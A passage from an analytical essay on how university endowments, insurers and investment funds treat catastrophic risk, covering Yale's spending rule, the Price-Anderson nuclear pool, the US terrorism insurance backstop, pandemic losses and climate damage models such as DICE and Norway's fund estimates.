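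A similar calculation for 2025 gives much the same answers. Yale had $954 million of federal grants and contracts and a $44.2 billion endowment that paid out $2.1 billion. If the endowment earned 4.5% after inflation, it could replace the grants and contracts and keep up its normal payments for about 24 years. According to Tait, donors have left only about a quarter of Yale's endowment income unrestricted. That quarter could replace the grants and contracts, on top of its normal payments, for about nine years.

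Later writers disagree about whether universities use this insurance properly. David Swensen, who ran Yale's endowment from 1985 to 2021, rejected Hansmann's conclusions. Conti-Brown, in *Scarcity amidst wealth*, argues that rich universities spent too little in the 2008 crisis, and suggests that they value the size of their endowments as a mark of status. Tait finds close ties between the people who run elite endowments and the finance industry that manages much of the money.

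### Short of cash in 2008, under pressure in 2025

Swensen's approach, which other rich universities copied, moved money out of bonds and into private equity, venture capital and other investments that are hard to sell. It earned high returns for decades, but it relies on a steady flow of cash. A private equity fund calls for its investors' money when it finds companies to buy, and pays them back when it sells companies. In a crash, funds stop selling companies but keep calling for money.

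Suppose an endowment has $50 million in private funds and $50 million in shares and bonds, and the shares and bonds fall to $30 million. If the university needs $5 million for salaries and the private funds call for another $5 million, the endowment must sell a third of its remaining shares and bonds at low prices, because its private funds are hard to sell.

The average endowment that Brown and colleagues studied lost 19.7% in the year to June 2009. Harvard's financial resources shrank by about a third and took more than a decade to recover, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard’s Endowment, Donations Rise—but the University Runs a Deficit*. Like the British pension funds in 2022, Harvard ran short of cash, even though it still had about $26 billion in its endowment. It had to raise $2.5 billion by selling bonds, and it paid banks almost $500 million to get out of interest-rate swaps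 on which it was losing money.

The federal government has recently put pressure on university endowments. Congress raised the tax on the investment income of the richest ones, and Yale's rate went from 1.4% to 8% on 1 July 2026. If an endowment earns 8% a year before inflation and all of it is taxable, the increase lowers its return by about half a percentage point. For Yale that would be about $230 million a year, or 11% of what it spent from the endowment in 2025, though the bill is smaller while gains remain unsold. Federal agencies also cancelled research grants at Yale and elsewhere. In the spring of 2025 the press reported that Harvard was negotiating to sell about $1 billion of its stakes in private equity funds, and that Yale was offering as much as $6 billion of its own.

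Strong market returns then helped the universities. Institutional Investor's *Elite Universities Boast Double-Digit Returns, But the Gains Aren't Spread Equally* gives returns for the 2026 financial year of 31.7% at Stanford and 10.3% at MIT. Harvard earned 27.1%, and its endowment grew by more than $11 billion to nearly $68 billion. In the same year it reduced its workforce and ran a deficit of $78.7 million in the unrestricted funds that pay for general operations. Its overall surplus of $100 million was small compared with the loss of federal research money and the new tax, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Stabilizes Finances With Strong Endowment Returns, Philanthropy* (2026).

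Harvard could have covered its deficit by withdrawing an extra 0.6% of its unrestricted endowment, even if only a fifth of the endowment is unrestricted, as Tait's figure for endowment income suggests. That does not show that Harvard was hoarding, because a university that expects to lose federal money for good benefits little from postponing cuts. Some of the endowment's gain may also be temporary. Huxiu's *最赚钱大学基金* (2026) reports that Harvard has 46% of its endowment in private equity and large stakes in SpaceX and in AI companies, and warns that a fall in valuations and a closed market for new share listings could cut off its cash at the same time. Universities with large endowments they could not sell were in that position in 2008.

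### A disaster that ends the university

Tobin's trustees assume that the university will never end, so they treat the yearly chance of its destruction as zero. Yale's spending formula also leaves out that chance. It uses last year's spending, market values, inflation and taxes. Yale describes its policies as protection against market swings and inflation. It keeps about 91% of the endowment in assets that it expects to behave like shares, and these assets would lose much of their value in a war or a collapse of trade.

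Hansmann considered endowments as insurance against the end of the institution, but found it difficult to name a once-prominent private university that had disappeared through financial hardship. His better examples of ruin are seizures by the state. The Chinese state took the wealth of Buddhist monasteries in 845, and the English crown took that of Christian monasteries in the sixteenth century, in part because people thought it excessive for the services the monasteries provided. The endowment tax is a similar but much milder measure. If great wealth attracts seizure, a trustee who saves more for the future may slightly raise the chance that the institution does not survive.

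Taken literally, Tobin's principle would make preventing catastrophe much more important than the spending rate. A university with a yearly chance h of being destroyed can expect to last about 1/h more years, or 1,000 years when h is 0.1%. Cutting h to 0.099% adds ten years. Yale spends $2.1 billion a year from its endowment, so those ten years are worth $21 billion to a trustee who gives every generation equal weight. At a discount rate of 5.25%, the return implicit in Yale's target, the same reduction is worth about $7 million today. Trustees who profess the principle but use the spending rule are applying two valuations that differ by a factor of almost 3,000.

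A sceptical trustee has good grounds to object that nobody can show that a particular grant reduces the chance of a nuclear war by a hundredth, and that undiscounted sums of this size would justify almost any speculative project. Donors have also tied most of the money to particular purposes, and a university exists to teach and do research. But research can itself reduce catastrophic risk, and Hansmann's point about investment applies here. Whenever trustees add a dollar to the endowment, they imply that it will do more good invested in shares than spent on research.

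Charitable foundations have more freedom, although American law makes them pay out at least 5% of their assets each year, a rule that does not apply to universities. Hansmann notes that few founders of large foundations required them to preserve their capital, and that most choose to do so anyway. Some critics think that wasteful. *When Time Isn't Money*, which defends the practice, describes a calculation by McKinsey consultants in which a foundation starts with $1,000, earns 10% a year and gives away 5%. Its grants over 50 years total $6,355, but discounted at 10% they are worth about $720 today, less than the founder put in. For catastrophe prevention, the critics' case is stronger than this calculation suggests, because a grant that lowers a yearly risk now protects every later year, while waiting leaves the risk higher in the meantime and the grant may come after the disaster, too late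 to protect anyone.

The Carnegie Corporation of New York, which Andrew Carnegie endowed in 1911, shows that a perpetual charity can act on distant catastrophic risk. It has funded work on avoiding nuclear war since the 1980s. It helped pay for research at Harvard on what would happen to Soviet nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union broke up, and that research informed the American programme, begun in 1991, to secure and dismantle them. Such spending depends on the foundation's board, which can drop a cause as freely as it took it up. The MacArthur Foundation, another large perpetual foundation that funded nuclear work, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field.

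## Insurers: the 1-in-200-year standard and what lies beyond it

Insurers have to include disasters in their prices, whereas Yale can leave the chance of a ruinous one out of its spending formula. An insurer must estimate how often events such as house fires and Florida hurricanes happen and what they cost, and it loses money when its estimates are too low. Insurers are therefore the institutional investors most likely to have a serious estimate of the risk of an improbable catastrophe.

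A premium has to cover the claims the insurer expects, its running costs, and a return for the investors whose capital backs the policies. That return depends on whether losses happen independently or all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million each year. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, even a 1-in-200 bad year costs only about $126 million, so the insurer needs about $26 million of capital on top of its premiums. Now suppose a single event causes all the losses, hitting every business at once in one year out of a hundred. The insurer still pays $100 million a year on average, but in the bad year it owes $10 billion, so it needs $9.9 billion of capital. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that capital at risk, the premium per business, before running costs, rises from about $10,100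 to about $59,500.

Few businesses will pay premiums of six times their expected loss, so insurers do well with fires and car crashes but have always struggled with wars and epidemics.

### Repricing every year

Insurance against storms and accidents usually lasts only a year, so an insurer that sees the danger grow can raise the price at renewal or decline to renew.

Suppose a $1 million warehouse has a 0.5% chance each year of being destroyed by a flood, and that chance rises to 2% over 30 years. The insurer charges about $5,000 a year at first and about $20,000 by the end. The trend costs the insurer nothing as long as it notices the change in time. The owner ends up paying $15,000 a year more, which has a present value of $300,000 at a 5% discount rate if it continues for ever. The owner therefore has a bigger financial stake than the insurer in the flood risk of the 2050s.

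Short contracts make sense because nobody can predict flood odds 30 years ahead with much confidence, and an insurer that fixed its price for that long would have to charge a lot for the uncertainty. Owners can also see from rising premiums that their risk is growing before a flood happens. But insurers with short contracts need to know this year's odds very well and have little reason to care about the odds in 2060.

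Insurers have had bad experiences with longer commitments. Liability policies written in the mid-20th century turned out to cover workers who fell ill from asbestos decades later, and the claims helped bring the insurance market Lloyd's of London close to collapse in the early 1990s. Many liability insurers now sell "claims-made" policies, which pay only for claims made while the policy is in force.

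### The 1-in-200-year standard

European regulators also set insurers' capital over a one-year horizon. The 1-in-200-year rule that EIOPA publishes is a 99.5% value at risk. It covers the insurer's existing policies and the business it expects to write in the next 12 months, but no later business. Britain has kept the standard since leaving the European Union, and Australia uses it too.

The standard aims to ensure that a typical firm has no more than a 1-in-200 chance of running out of capital in a given year. At that level of risk, an insurer has a 39% chance of suffering such a loss at least once in a century. If 100 insurers faced entirely separate risks, the chance that at least one would suffer it in a single year would also be 39%. Regulators can cope with isolated losses like these, but would find it much harder to cope with a catastrophe, which could cause all 100 losses at once.

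The rule covers "all quantifiable risks", including those from claims, markets, credit and operations. An insurer can therefore comply without any estimate for a disaster it considers impossible to quantify. Pandemics are covered, and for life insurers the standard European formula treats a 1-in-200 pandemic as adding 0.15 percentage points to death rates for one year, or 150 extra deaths per 100,000 insured people. An engineered pandemic that killed 5% of them would cause about 33 times as many deaths.

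Like any value at risk, the standard ignores the size of losses beyond the cut-off. Suppose that each year an insurer has a 0.9% chance of losing $1 billion and a 0.1% chance of losing $50 billion, and otherwise loses less than $1 billion. Its value at risk under the standard is $1 billion, and would still be $1 billion if the larger loss were $500 billion.

| Measure over one year | Worst loss is $50 billion | Worst loss is $500 billion |
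|---|---|---|
| Value at risk at 99.5% | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected shortfall at 99.5% | $10.8 billion | $100.8 billion |
| Expected shortfall at 99% | $5.9 billion | $50.9 billion |

The $10.8 billion figure is the average loss across the worst 0.5% of outcomes. Four-fifths of those outcomes are losses of $1 billion and one-fifth are losses of $50 billion, so the average in billions is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 50.

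Switzerland and Bermuda, where several of the world's largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers) are based, use expected shortfall at 99% over one year. American state regulators add up separate charges for each kind of risk, and their charge for hurricanes and earthquakes starts from a 1-in-100-year loss. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009) lets an insurer with its own approved model use a different risk measure or time period from the European standard, as long as policyholders are equally well protected.

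Expected shortfall rises with the bigger loss, but using it would not make insurers hold $500 billion. Hardly any insurer has $50 billion to set aside for a single risk. A sensible firm facing that requirement would cap its policies or exclude the cause, and the loss would fall on someone the regulator's calculation leaves out.

### Losses beyond the capital

An insurer's shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose no more than they invested. Suppose the insurer in the table holds exactly the $1 billion that the European standard requires. If claims reach $50 billion, the shareholders lose $1 billion and $49 billion goes unpaid. If the chance of this is 0.1% a year, the average yearly cost is $1 million to the shareholders and $49 million to other people. If the possible loss grows to $500 billion, the shareholders' average cost is still $1 million, but the cost to others rises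 to $499 million.

Those others include policyholders with worthless policies, accident victims with nobody to sue, and taxpayers. Many places also have guarantee funds, which pay some of a failed insurer's claims by charging the remaining insurers. This works when one firm fails and the rest are healthy.

A board that thought only of its shareholders might collect premiums for the $50 billion risk, but regulators, rating agencies and the value of staying in business, among other things, discourage it. Insurers seldom promise such sums anyway. They limit what each policy will pay and exclude causes that could strike everybody at once. These terms remove most of the tail from insurers' books long before any insurer goes bankrupt.

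### Nuclear accidents

American electricity companies in the 1950s were reluctant to build reactors without affordable liability insurance, and insurers had no accident record from which to set a price. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Insurers pooled their money in a joint venture, now called American Nuclear Insurers, so that no firm would bear the cost of an accident alone. According to *Response Sheet* (Hanson, 2021), an edited draft of the nuclear regulator's report to Congress, the pool originally covered the first $60 million of harm to the public, the government promised another $500 million, and the law capped the industry's liability at the total of $560 million.

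In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's guarantee with one from the industry. If an accident exhausted one reactor's insurance, the owners of all the other reactors would have to contribute. Once the 80th large reactor was licensed in November 1982, the private money available exceeded $560 million, and the federal guarantee for large reactors ended. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts.

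| Who pays for harm to the public | Amount |
|---|---|
| The insurance pool | $500 million per site |
| Owners of all 95 participating reactors, after the accident | up to $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion |
| The same owners, through a 5% surcharge | about $0.8 billion |
| Whoever Congress chooses | anything above about $16.3 billion |

The law commits Congress to consider further compensation but names no source for the money. It also limits the owners' contributions to $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take nearly seven years.

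The system has worked well for the accidents that have happened. When the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and some families later returned what they had not spent. The pool had $140 million of cover available and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

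Hanson's draft estimates the total damage from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan at more than $200 billion, and the Congressional Research Service cites press reports of more than $90 billion in harm to the public. The liability limit for an American accident that also involved three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion. The regulator accepts that the damage from some improbable accidents could exceed all the money available.

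An insurance pool that can lose at most $500 million loses the same amount whether an accident does $1 billion of damage or $200 billion. The average site paid a premium of about $1.5 million in 2025, or 0.3% of the sum insured. Nobody pays a premium for damage above $16.3 billion. Critics call this a subsidy, and by a rough calculation it could be a large one. If each reactor had a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $200 billion accident each year, damage above the cap would average about $1.8 million per reactor each year, more than the $1.1 million premium for a site with one reactor. Supporters of the Act answer that victims would wait much longer for money from the ordinary courts, and might never get it from a bankrupt operator.

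Ordinary insurers exclude nuclear accidents from every property and liability policy in the United States, so a family living beside a reactor cannot insure its house against a meltdown and depends on the Act. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the pool's willingness to take on risk has hardly grown since 1957. Adjusted for inflation, its original $60 million would be worth nearly $700 million today, more than the current $500 million. Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, and so has an interest in showing that insurers can handle new technologies.

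The government still carries the risk for small reactors. A reactor with a capacity below 100 megawatts needs at most $74 million of insurance, and the government would pay any further damages up to the old limit of $560 million. Congress has extended the government's authority to offer this cover to new reactors until the end of 2065, which may be the longest horizon in American insurance law.

### Terrorism

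Before September 2001, American business insurance policies covered terrorism at no extra charge. Trout notes that American insurers reacted little to earlier attacks, in the United States and abroad, that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They had a recent warning from Britain. Insurers there withdrew terrorism cover after the IRA bombed the City of London in 1992, and the government had to support a new insurance pool the following year.

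The attacks of 11 September cost insurers $32.5 billion out of total damage of about $80 billion, at the prices of the time. Insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude terrorism, and most regulators agreed by early 2002, according to Hemenway (2026), in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*. Where cover was still available, it became extremely expensive, and Chicago's O'Hare airport paid over 275 times as much per dollar of cover as before. Construction stalled because lenders will not finance an uninsured skyscraper. The loss of cover also grounded aircraft, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

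In November 2002, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which created a government backstop, a promise to pay losses above what private insurers will bear. Insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover, though businesses may decline it. If the Treasury certifies an attack as terrorism and losses are large enough, each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of cover. The Treasury pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that deductible.

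Suppose an insurer with $1 billion of such premiums faces $3 billion of claims. It pays $760 million, which is the first $200 million plus a fifth of the remaining $2.8 billion, and the Treasury pays the other $2.24 billion. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, although the Treasury can later recover much of what it spends through a surcharge on policyholders. Neither the Treasury nor an insurer that has met its deductible has to pay for insured losses above $100 billion in a year.

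As with nuclear accidents, nobody has agreed to cover the largest losses from terrorism. Insurers generally exclude nuclear, biological and chemical damage from their other policies, and those that do may exclude it from terrorism cover too. The backstop is much better suited to another attack on office towers than to the release of an engineered virus.

No attack has ever triggered the programme, so it is hard to say how well it would work. When Congress briefly let the Act lapse at the end of 2014, exclusions that insurers had filed with state regulators in case of a lapse took effect at once and without notice to policyholders, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from the Office of Senator Crapo. Insurers were still unwilling to carry the risk without the government, despite twelve years without an attack that triggered the programme and a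 growing trade in computer models of terrorist attacks.

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act now runs until the end of 2027. The House of Representatives passed a seven-year extension on 29 June 2026 (InsureReinsure (2026), *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034*), and the Senate passed its own without objection on 28 September (Hemenway (2026), *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The two versions differ on important thresholds (Rosanes (2026), *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). On 7 December, Newsroom America listed a House vote on a terrorism insurance bill for the next day.

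### Pandemics

Insurers faced the financial risk of pandemics in several lines of business and handled it very differently in each. Life insurers cover deaths, so they plan for epidemics using historical death rates and epidemiological models. Trout finds that they came through Covid fairly well. It helped that the disease mostly killed old people, who are less likely than working-age parents to have large life policies.

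Business-interruption insurance replaces a firm's income when it has to close, usually because of physical damage such as a fire. After the 2003 SARS outbreak emptied hotels and restaurants in Asia, American insurers introduced a standard exclusion in 2006 for losses caused by viruses and bacteria, but many policies did not include it. Some British policies promised to pay if an infectious disease broke out nearby or the authorities closed the premises. The insurers who sold them had a local outbreak in mind, perhaps food poisoning in a hotel kitchen.

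When governments closed much of the economy in 2020, businesses claimed on their business interruption insurance and insurers refused to pay. The British financial regulator brought a test case on behalf of policyholders, and in January 2021 the Supreme Court ruled mostly in their favour. American businesses mostly lost, because courts held that a virus does not cause the "direct physical loss or damage" that their policies required. Insurers in general took heavy losses on business interruption cover. Cyber insurers also faced an unexpected jump in claims in 2020 and 2021, because criminals took advantage of the hurried move to working from home.

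In May 2020 members of Congress proposed a Pandemic Risk Insurance Act modelled on the terrorism programme. The government would have paid 95% of losses above insurers' deductibles, up to $750 billion a year. Much of the insurance industry opposed it. Trade associations argued that private companies could not insure a pandemic even with that much help, and proposed that the government pay businesses directly. The bill failed. In Britain, insurance executives suggested a "Pandemic Re" based on the terrorism pool, but the government did not take it up.

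The industry's argument has some force. Premiums from the rest of the country can pay for a terrorist attack that damages a few streets, but a pandemic closes businesses everywhere in the same month and usually drags down the investments that insurers would have to sell. In the example of the 10,000 businesses, the insurer collects $100 million a year in premiums and would need a century to save the $10 billion to cover one pandemic, which could arrive in the third year. A government can borrow the money afterwards and repay it over decades.

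Businesses and taxpayers now bear the risk of extreme pandemic losses, with no agreement about who will pay what. The American government lent about $800 billion to small firms under one emergency programme in 2020 and 2021 and forgave most of it. Because this help was free and came after the event, firms had no financial reason to prepare for a closure beforehand. Without an insurance backstop, there was also no premium from which politicians might have judged the size of the risk.

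### Insurers as private regulators

Even if insurers pass on the worst losses, they might still make disasters less likely. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers can act much like regulators. An insurer has to estimate harm and work out which precautions are worthwhile, and it can charge less to customers who take them. It can also inspect premises, refuse bad risks, pay for research and lobby for stricter laws. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 with cases in which insurers failed to work together, cut prices to win customers, or encouraged customers to follow procedures only for show and keep quiet about problems. Trout tries to identify when each side of this debate is right.

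Whether insurance reduces harm depends on two opposite effects. For example, a chemical company might have $100 million of assets and a plant with a 1% yearly chance of an explosion that would do $1 billion of damage to its neighbours. A safety system costing $2 million a year would halve that chance. It would prevent $5 million of damage a year on average, so it would be well worth buying. But the company cannot lose more than $100 million, so the system would save it only about $0.5 million a year, and it would not buy it. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof", because no court can collect money that it doesn't have.

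Now suppose the law requires the company to insure itself for the full $1 billion. If the insurer can check that the safety system works, it can cut the premium by $5 million, and the company installs the system. If the insurer can't check, the premium is $10 million with or without the system. The company then has even less reason to be careful than before, because the insurer will pay for the explosion, a problem known as moral hazard. Ben-Shahar and Logue's examples are mostly of insurers who could check, and Abraham and Schwarcz's are mostly of insurers who couldn't or didn't bother.

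The size of the policy matters as much as the inspection. If the explosion would do $100 billion of damage but the policy pays at most $1 billion, halving the chance is worth $500 million a year to society but only $5 million to the insurer. The plant's owner may still take precautions that prevent both small and large accidents. But a precaution that only reduces the damage from the worst accidents, such as building the plant far from a city, earns no discount if the damage would exceed the policy limit even there.

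#### Where insurers have helped

Insurers have helped reduce some ordinary dangers. They founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to address electrical hazards, and its tests of electrical goods became a standard. Trout and colleagues also credit a project that pooled medical malpractice claims and used them to improve medical practice with helping to reduce deaths sharply. These hazards killed people often enough to produce data, and insurers paid for most of the harm.

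Reinsurers have done something similar for natural catastrophes, where they bear a good share of the largest losses. They employ geophysicists and meteorologists and pay for much of the modelling of storms and earthquakes. In 1973 the German company Munich Re drew attention to the effect of a warming atmosphere on floods, long before most governments took an interest. Such early warnings serve the public, but they cost little for a business that can raise its prices every year and may sell more cover to worried customers.

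Nuclear power offers the best evidence that insurers can supervise a catastrophic risk. American Nuclear Insurers inspects every site and adds a surcharge for those it judges less safe. Trout reports that its ratings agree with those of the government regulator and with a confidential safety index kept by the industry. He also cites a 1981 study that used premiums to estimate how often insurers expected a serious reactor accident. The estimate was about once in 400 reactor-years, compared with once in 20,000 in the government's best-known study. A 1992 analysis of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate.

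That is impressive, but it proves less than it seems to. If serious accidents happened once in 400 reactor-years, a fleet of a hundred reactors would have one about every four years, and American power companies have had none since 1979. Perhaps the estimate was too high, or perhaps plants became much safer after Three Mile Island, in which case regulators and the industry deserve some of the credit. The surcharges also look too small to change anybody's behaviour. Even a 20% surcharge on a $1.1 million premium is $220,000, while a large reactor generates roughly $300 million of electricity a year. Congress, not the insurance pool, created a more plausible incentive, which is the duty to pay up to $158 million after somebody else's accident. That duty gives every owner a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country.

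#### Where they have not

Trout distinguishes known unknowns, dangers that insurers recognise but cannot measure precisely, from unknown unknowns, which they never think of. He thinks insurers price the known unknowns competently. The WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks of 2017 cost them about $3 billion, yet claims and related costs that year were only 32.4% of premiums in American cyber insurance. He counts the terrorist attacks of 2001 and the side effects of Covid among the unknown unknowns, and adds that governments and markets did not foresee them any better.

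This is a little generous. British insurers had faced catastrophic terrorism nine years before 2001, and the American virus exclusion dates from 14 years before Covid. At least part of the industry had noticed that a pandemic could close businesses and had excluded that risk from its contracts. Trout himself says that cyber insurers owe some of their steady profits to exclusions and to lower limits for catastrophic events. He collects estimates that a 1-in-250-year cyber disaster in the United States would cost insurers $30 billion, while a Lloyd's scenario puts the cost to the whole economy at $1.1 trillion over five years. The two figures are for different events and cannot be compared exactly, but insurers would clearly pay only a small part of the losses.

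Abraham and Schwarcz therefore seem closer to the truth about the far tail, while Ben-Shahar and Logue seem closer about the risks that insurers keep. Trout accepts much of this. He thinks that insurance struggles with harm that is widely spread, slow to appear or hard to trace to one culprit, and that it could do most good for catastrophic accidents, but only if governments intervene. He proposes a law requiring developers of advanced AI to buy a large amount of cover for a few specified catastrophes, and barring them from buying it from an insurer they own. He would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the whole industry, because it would not have to cut prices or lower its standards to win customers. The model is plainly the nuclear pool, which operators joined because they could not get a licence without insurance.

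## Climate scenarios: how funds model a slow catastrophe

Unlike insurers, universal owners cannot pass their worst losses on to others. Climate change is the best-documented test of how these investors treat a distant danger whose worst outcomes are unlikely but severe. Scientists have measured the warming and understand its cause, and regulators have pressed funds for a decade to estimate what it could cost them.

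### The tragedy of the horizon

In *Breaking the tragedy of the horizon*, a 2015 speech to insurers at Lloyd's of London, Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, argued that the worst effects of climate change will arrive after the period over which most banks, investors and officials plan. They will fall on later generations, and the present one has no direct incentive to prevent them. He put the horizon at two to three years for monetary policy and about a decade for financial stability, according to the trade magazine The Accountant. By the time climate change became a defining issue for financial stability, he said, "it may already be too late". In *A New Horizon* (2019), he warned more specifically that it could by then be too late to hold warming at 2°C.

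FCLTGlobal's figure for the average investment horizon, about five and a half years, would put most institutional investors inside Carney's description. Pension funds and sovereign wealth funds ought to be exceptions, since their obligations outlast any credit cycle, but the figure suggests that most are not.

Carney's main remedy was disclosure. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that he chaired, set up a task force that asked companies and investors to publish what different amounts of warming would do to them. Regulators in many countries then made this compulsory for financial firms. *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* (Trust, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), a report by the British actuaries' professional body and the University of Exeter, cites surveys by the Global Association of Risk Professionals in which the share of firms using climate scenarios rose from under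 half in 2019 to over 80% in 2022. Of 51 firms surveyed in more detail, nearly 60% tested horizons of one to five years, and 80% tested horizons of five to ten years and longer. Carney got investors to look past the credit cycle, but their results depended on their models.

### From a warming path to a share price

A climate scenario is a chain of models, and most firms buy much of it from outside suppliers. It starts with an assumed path for greenhouse gas emissions, which a climate model turns into a path for temperature. A "damage function" converts the temperature path into lost economic output. An economic model spreads that loss over countries and years, and the fund then estimates how slower growth would affect the prices of its shares and bonds.

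The damage function does most of the work. The best-known version comes from DICE, a model by the economist William Nordhaus, and it is quadratic:

D = a × T²

Here T is warming in degrees Celsius since pre-industrial times, and D is the share of world output lost. Some economists have estimated the loss at about 2% for 3°C of warming, which puts a at about 0.22%. At 6°C, more than scientists expect by 2100 even on the highest emissions path, the formula gives a loss of 8%. An economy growing at 2% a year makes that up in about four years, so by this formula people in 2100 would be as rich at 6°C as they would have been in 2096 without warming. The formula gives a total loss only when warming passes 21°C.

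The data do not require losses to rise with the square of warming. Raising T to the power of 4.6 gives the same 2% loss at 3°C and a 50% loss at 6°C. At today's warming of about 1.3°C, the quadratic curve implies a loss of 0.4% of world output and the steeper one 0.04%. That difference is too small to detect in noisy GDP statistics, so economists cannot yet tell from experience which curve is right.

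The last step, discounting future losses to present value, shrinks the loss again. The share in the Norwegian stress-test example is worth 100, with dividends growing by 3% a year. If climate damage cuts dividend growth to 2.8% permanently, starting now, the share falls to 91. If the slowdown starts in 50 years, the share loses only about 3.5. Even if companies stopped paying dividends after 50 years, the share would lose only 38% of its value today, because the other 62% comes from dividends paid before then. That is less than the 53% that shares lose in the Norwegian fund's AI correction scenario. A loss in present value is therefore a poor measure of how bad the distant future would be for the people living in it.

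### What Norway's fund estimates

Climate is the only danger for which Norway's sovereign wealth fund publishes estimates reaching decades past the few years its stress tests cover. Since 2021 its manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, has used a bottom-up model from the data company MSCI that estimates the damage to each company from storms, floods, heat and other hazards and adds up the results. The manager's *Climate and nature disclosures 2025* puts the loss from these hazards through 2080 at 1–8% of the present value of the fund's shares.

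Norges Bank Investment Management's *Climate and nature disclosures 2024* calls the commercial model's physical losses "implausibly low" and compares them with results from the manager's own method, which starts from the whole economy. For the fund's American shares, under current policies and with warming of up to 3°C by 2100, the commercial model gave a loss of 2% and the manager's method gave 19%. With warming of up to 4.5°C, the commercial model's loss rose only to 4%. That model adds up damage to individual sites, such as flooded factories, so it leaves out inflation, migration and disruption to trade.

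The bottom-up results, taken at face value, could also mislead a trustee into lobbying against climate policy. In the 2025 edition, the fund's shares lose 10% to policy costs, net of gains from new technology, if orderly climate policy limits warming to 1.5°C, but only 1% in a fragmented world that warms by 3°C. Adding the largest physical loss, 8%, brings the loss in the hotter world to 9%, still slightly less than under orderly policy. The fund's managers say it stands to gain from an orderly transition, but that makes sense only if physical losses are much larger than the model shows.

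Norges Bank Investment Management describes its method in *Economic impacts and pricing of climate risk* (2026). Its analysts first estimate how weather affects growth by comparing each region's growth in unusually hot years with its growth in ordinary ones, after removing fixed differences between regions, shocks that hit every region in the same year, and each region's own trend. They find that in a country with an average temperature of 20°C, an extra quarter of a degree lowers annual growth ten years later by as much as 0.3 percentage points. They then apply this estimate to a path in which warming reaches 2.7°C by 2100, assuming that dividend growth falls by as much as GDP growth while interest rates and the risk premium stay the same.

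The loss is 8% if warming stops in 2100 and 10% if it continues. In a harsher case, where investors have already allowed for 2.7°C but the world turns out to be on a much hotter path, shares lose 12%.

These figures are about half of the previous year's 19% because the analysts replaced their damage function, not because of any change in the climate. The earlier function came from a 2024 *Nature* paper by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, and a network of central banks had also adopted it for its official scenarios. The three retracted the paper in December 2025 after other researchers found errors in its regional economic data. With the original function, the new loss would have been 14–21%. The results depend on the choice of data even more than the retraction suggests. When they used national instead of regional statistics, the analysts found that countries about as warm as the United States gained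 from warming. The analysts' weather variables also explain at most 3% of the variation in growth left after the other adjustments.

The managers think both methods probably underestimate the damage. The fund's extreme weather stress test gives a reason to agree, because it cuts the value of the fund's shares by 24%, more than twice the loss the fund attributes to a century of warming. The stress test assumes that investors panic and demand a higher risk premium, which the long-run estimate does not.

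Research that the fund supported at the University of Minnesota models a complete collapse of wild pollination, marine fisheries and timber supply from forests by 2030. The estimated direct cost is only 2% of world GDP, and 85% of that comes from timber. Food is a small part of GDP because it is cheap, but its price would rise if fish and pollinators disappeared. The fund's managers point out that inflation, trade disruption and political instability would add to the loss.

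### The critics' figures

In *Loading the DICE Against Pension Funds* (2023), written for the think tank Carbon Tracker, the economist Steve Keen argued that investment consultants had been telling pension funds that even severe warming would hardly affect their members' savings. He traced this advice to a small group of economists and attacked their methods. Some of them had compared incomes in warm and cool places today and treated the difference as the effect of global warming. But a hot region today can borrow from cooler ones and buy their grain, which would be harder if every region were getting hotter at once. Others had assumed that climate change barely affects indoor work, which makes up most of a modern economy.

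Trust and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from an actuarial perspective. They compare the usual damage functions to a model of the *Titanic* hitting an iceberg that rules out the possibility of sinking, because the functions largely exclude sea-level rise, mass migration and tipping points, the thresholds beyond which an ice sheet or a rainforest changes irreversibly. In a widely used set of scenarios, the scenario with the most fossil fuel use and more than 4°C of warming also has the highest income per head at the end of the century.

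Several other estimates are harsher. The central banks' network estimated that 3.2°C of warming would reduce world GDP by 18% by 2100, and warned that this left out extreme weather, rising seas and conflict. Cambridge Econometrics, a consultancy, estimated a 65% loss at 4°C. Ortec Finance, which uses Cambridge Econometrics' model, estimated 73% if the transition away from fossil fuels fails. The Thinking Ahead Institute estimated that existing financial assets could lose 50–60% of their value if tipping points are included, against about 15% if the world acts to stay well below 2°C.

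| Estimate | Assumed warming | What is lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norges Bank Investment Management, commercial model | up to 3°C by 2100 | value of American shares | 2% |
| Norges Bank Investment Management, own method, 2024 | up to 3°C by 2100 | value of American shares | 19% |
| Norges Bank Investment Management, own method, 2026 | 2.7°C by 2100 | value of shares | 8–10% |
| Central banks' network, in Trust and colleagues | 3.2°C | world GDP in 2100 | 18% |
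| Cambridge Econometrics, in Trust and colleagues | 4°C | world GDP in 2100 | 65% |
| Thinking Ahead Institute, in Trust and colleagues | no further action, with tipping points | value of existing financial assets | 50–60% |

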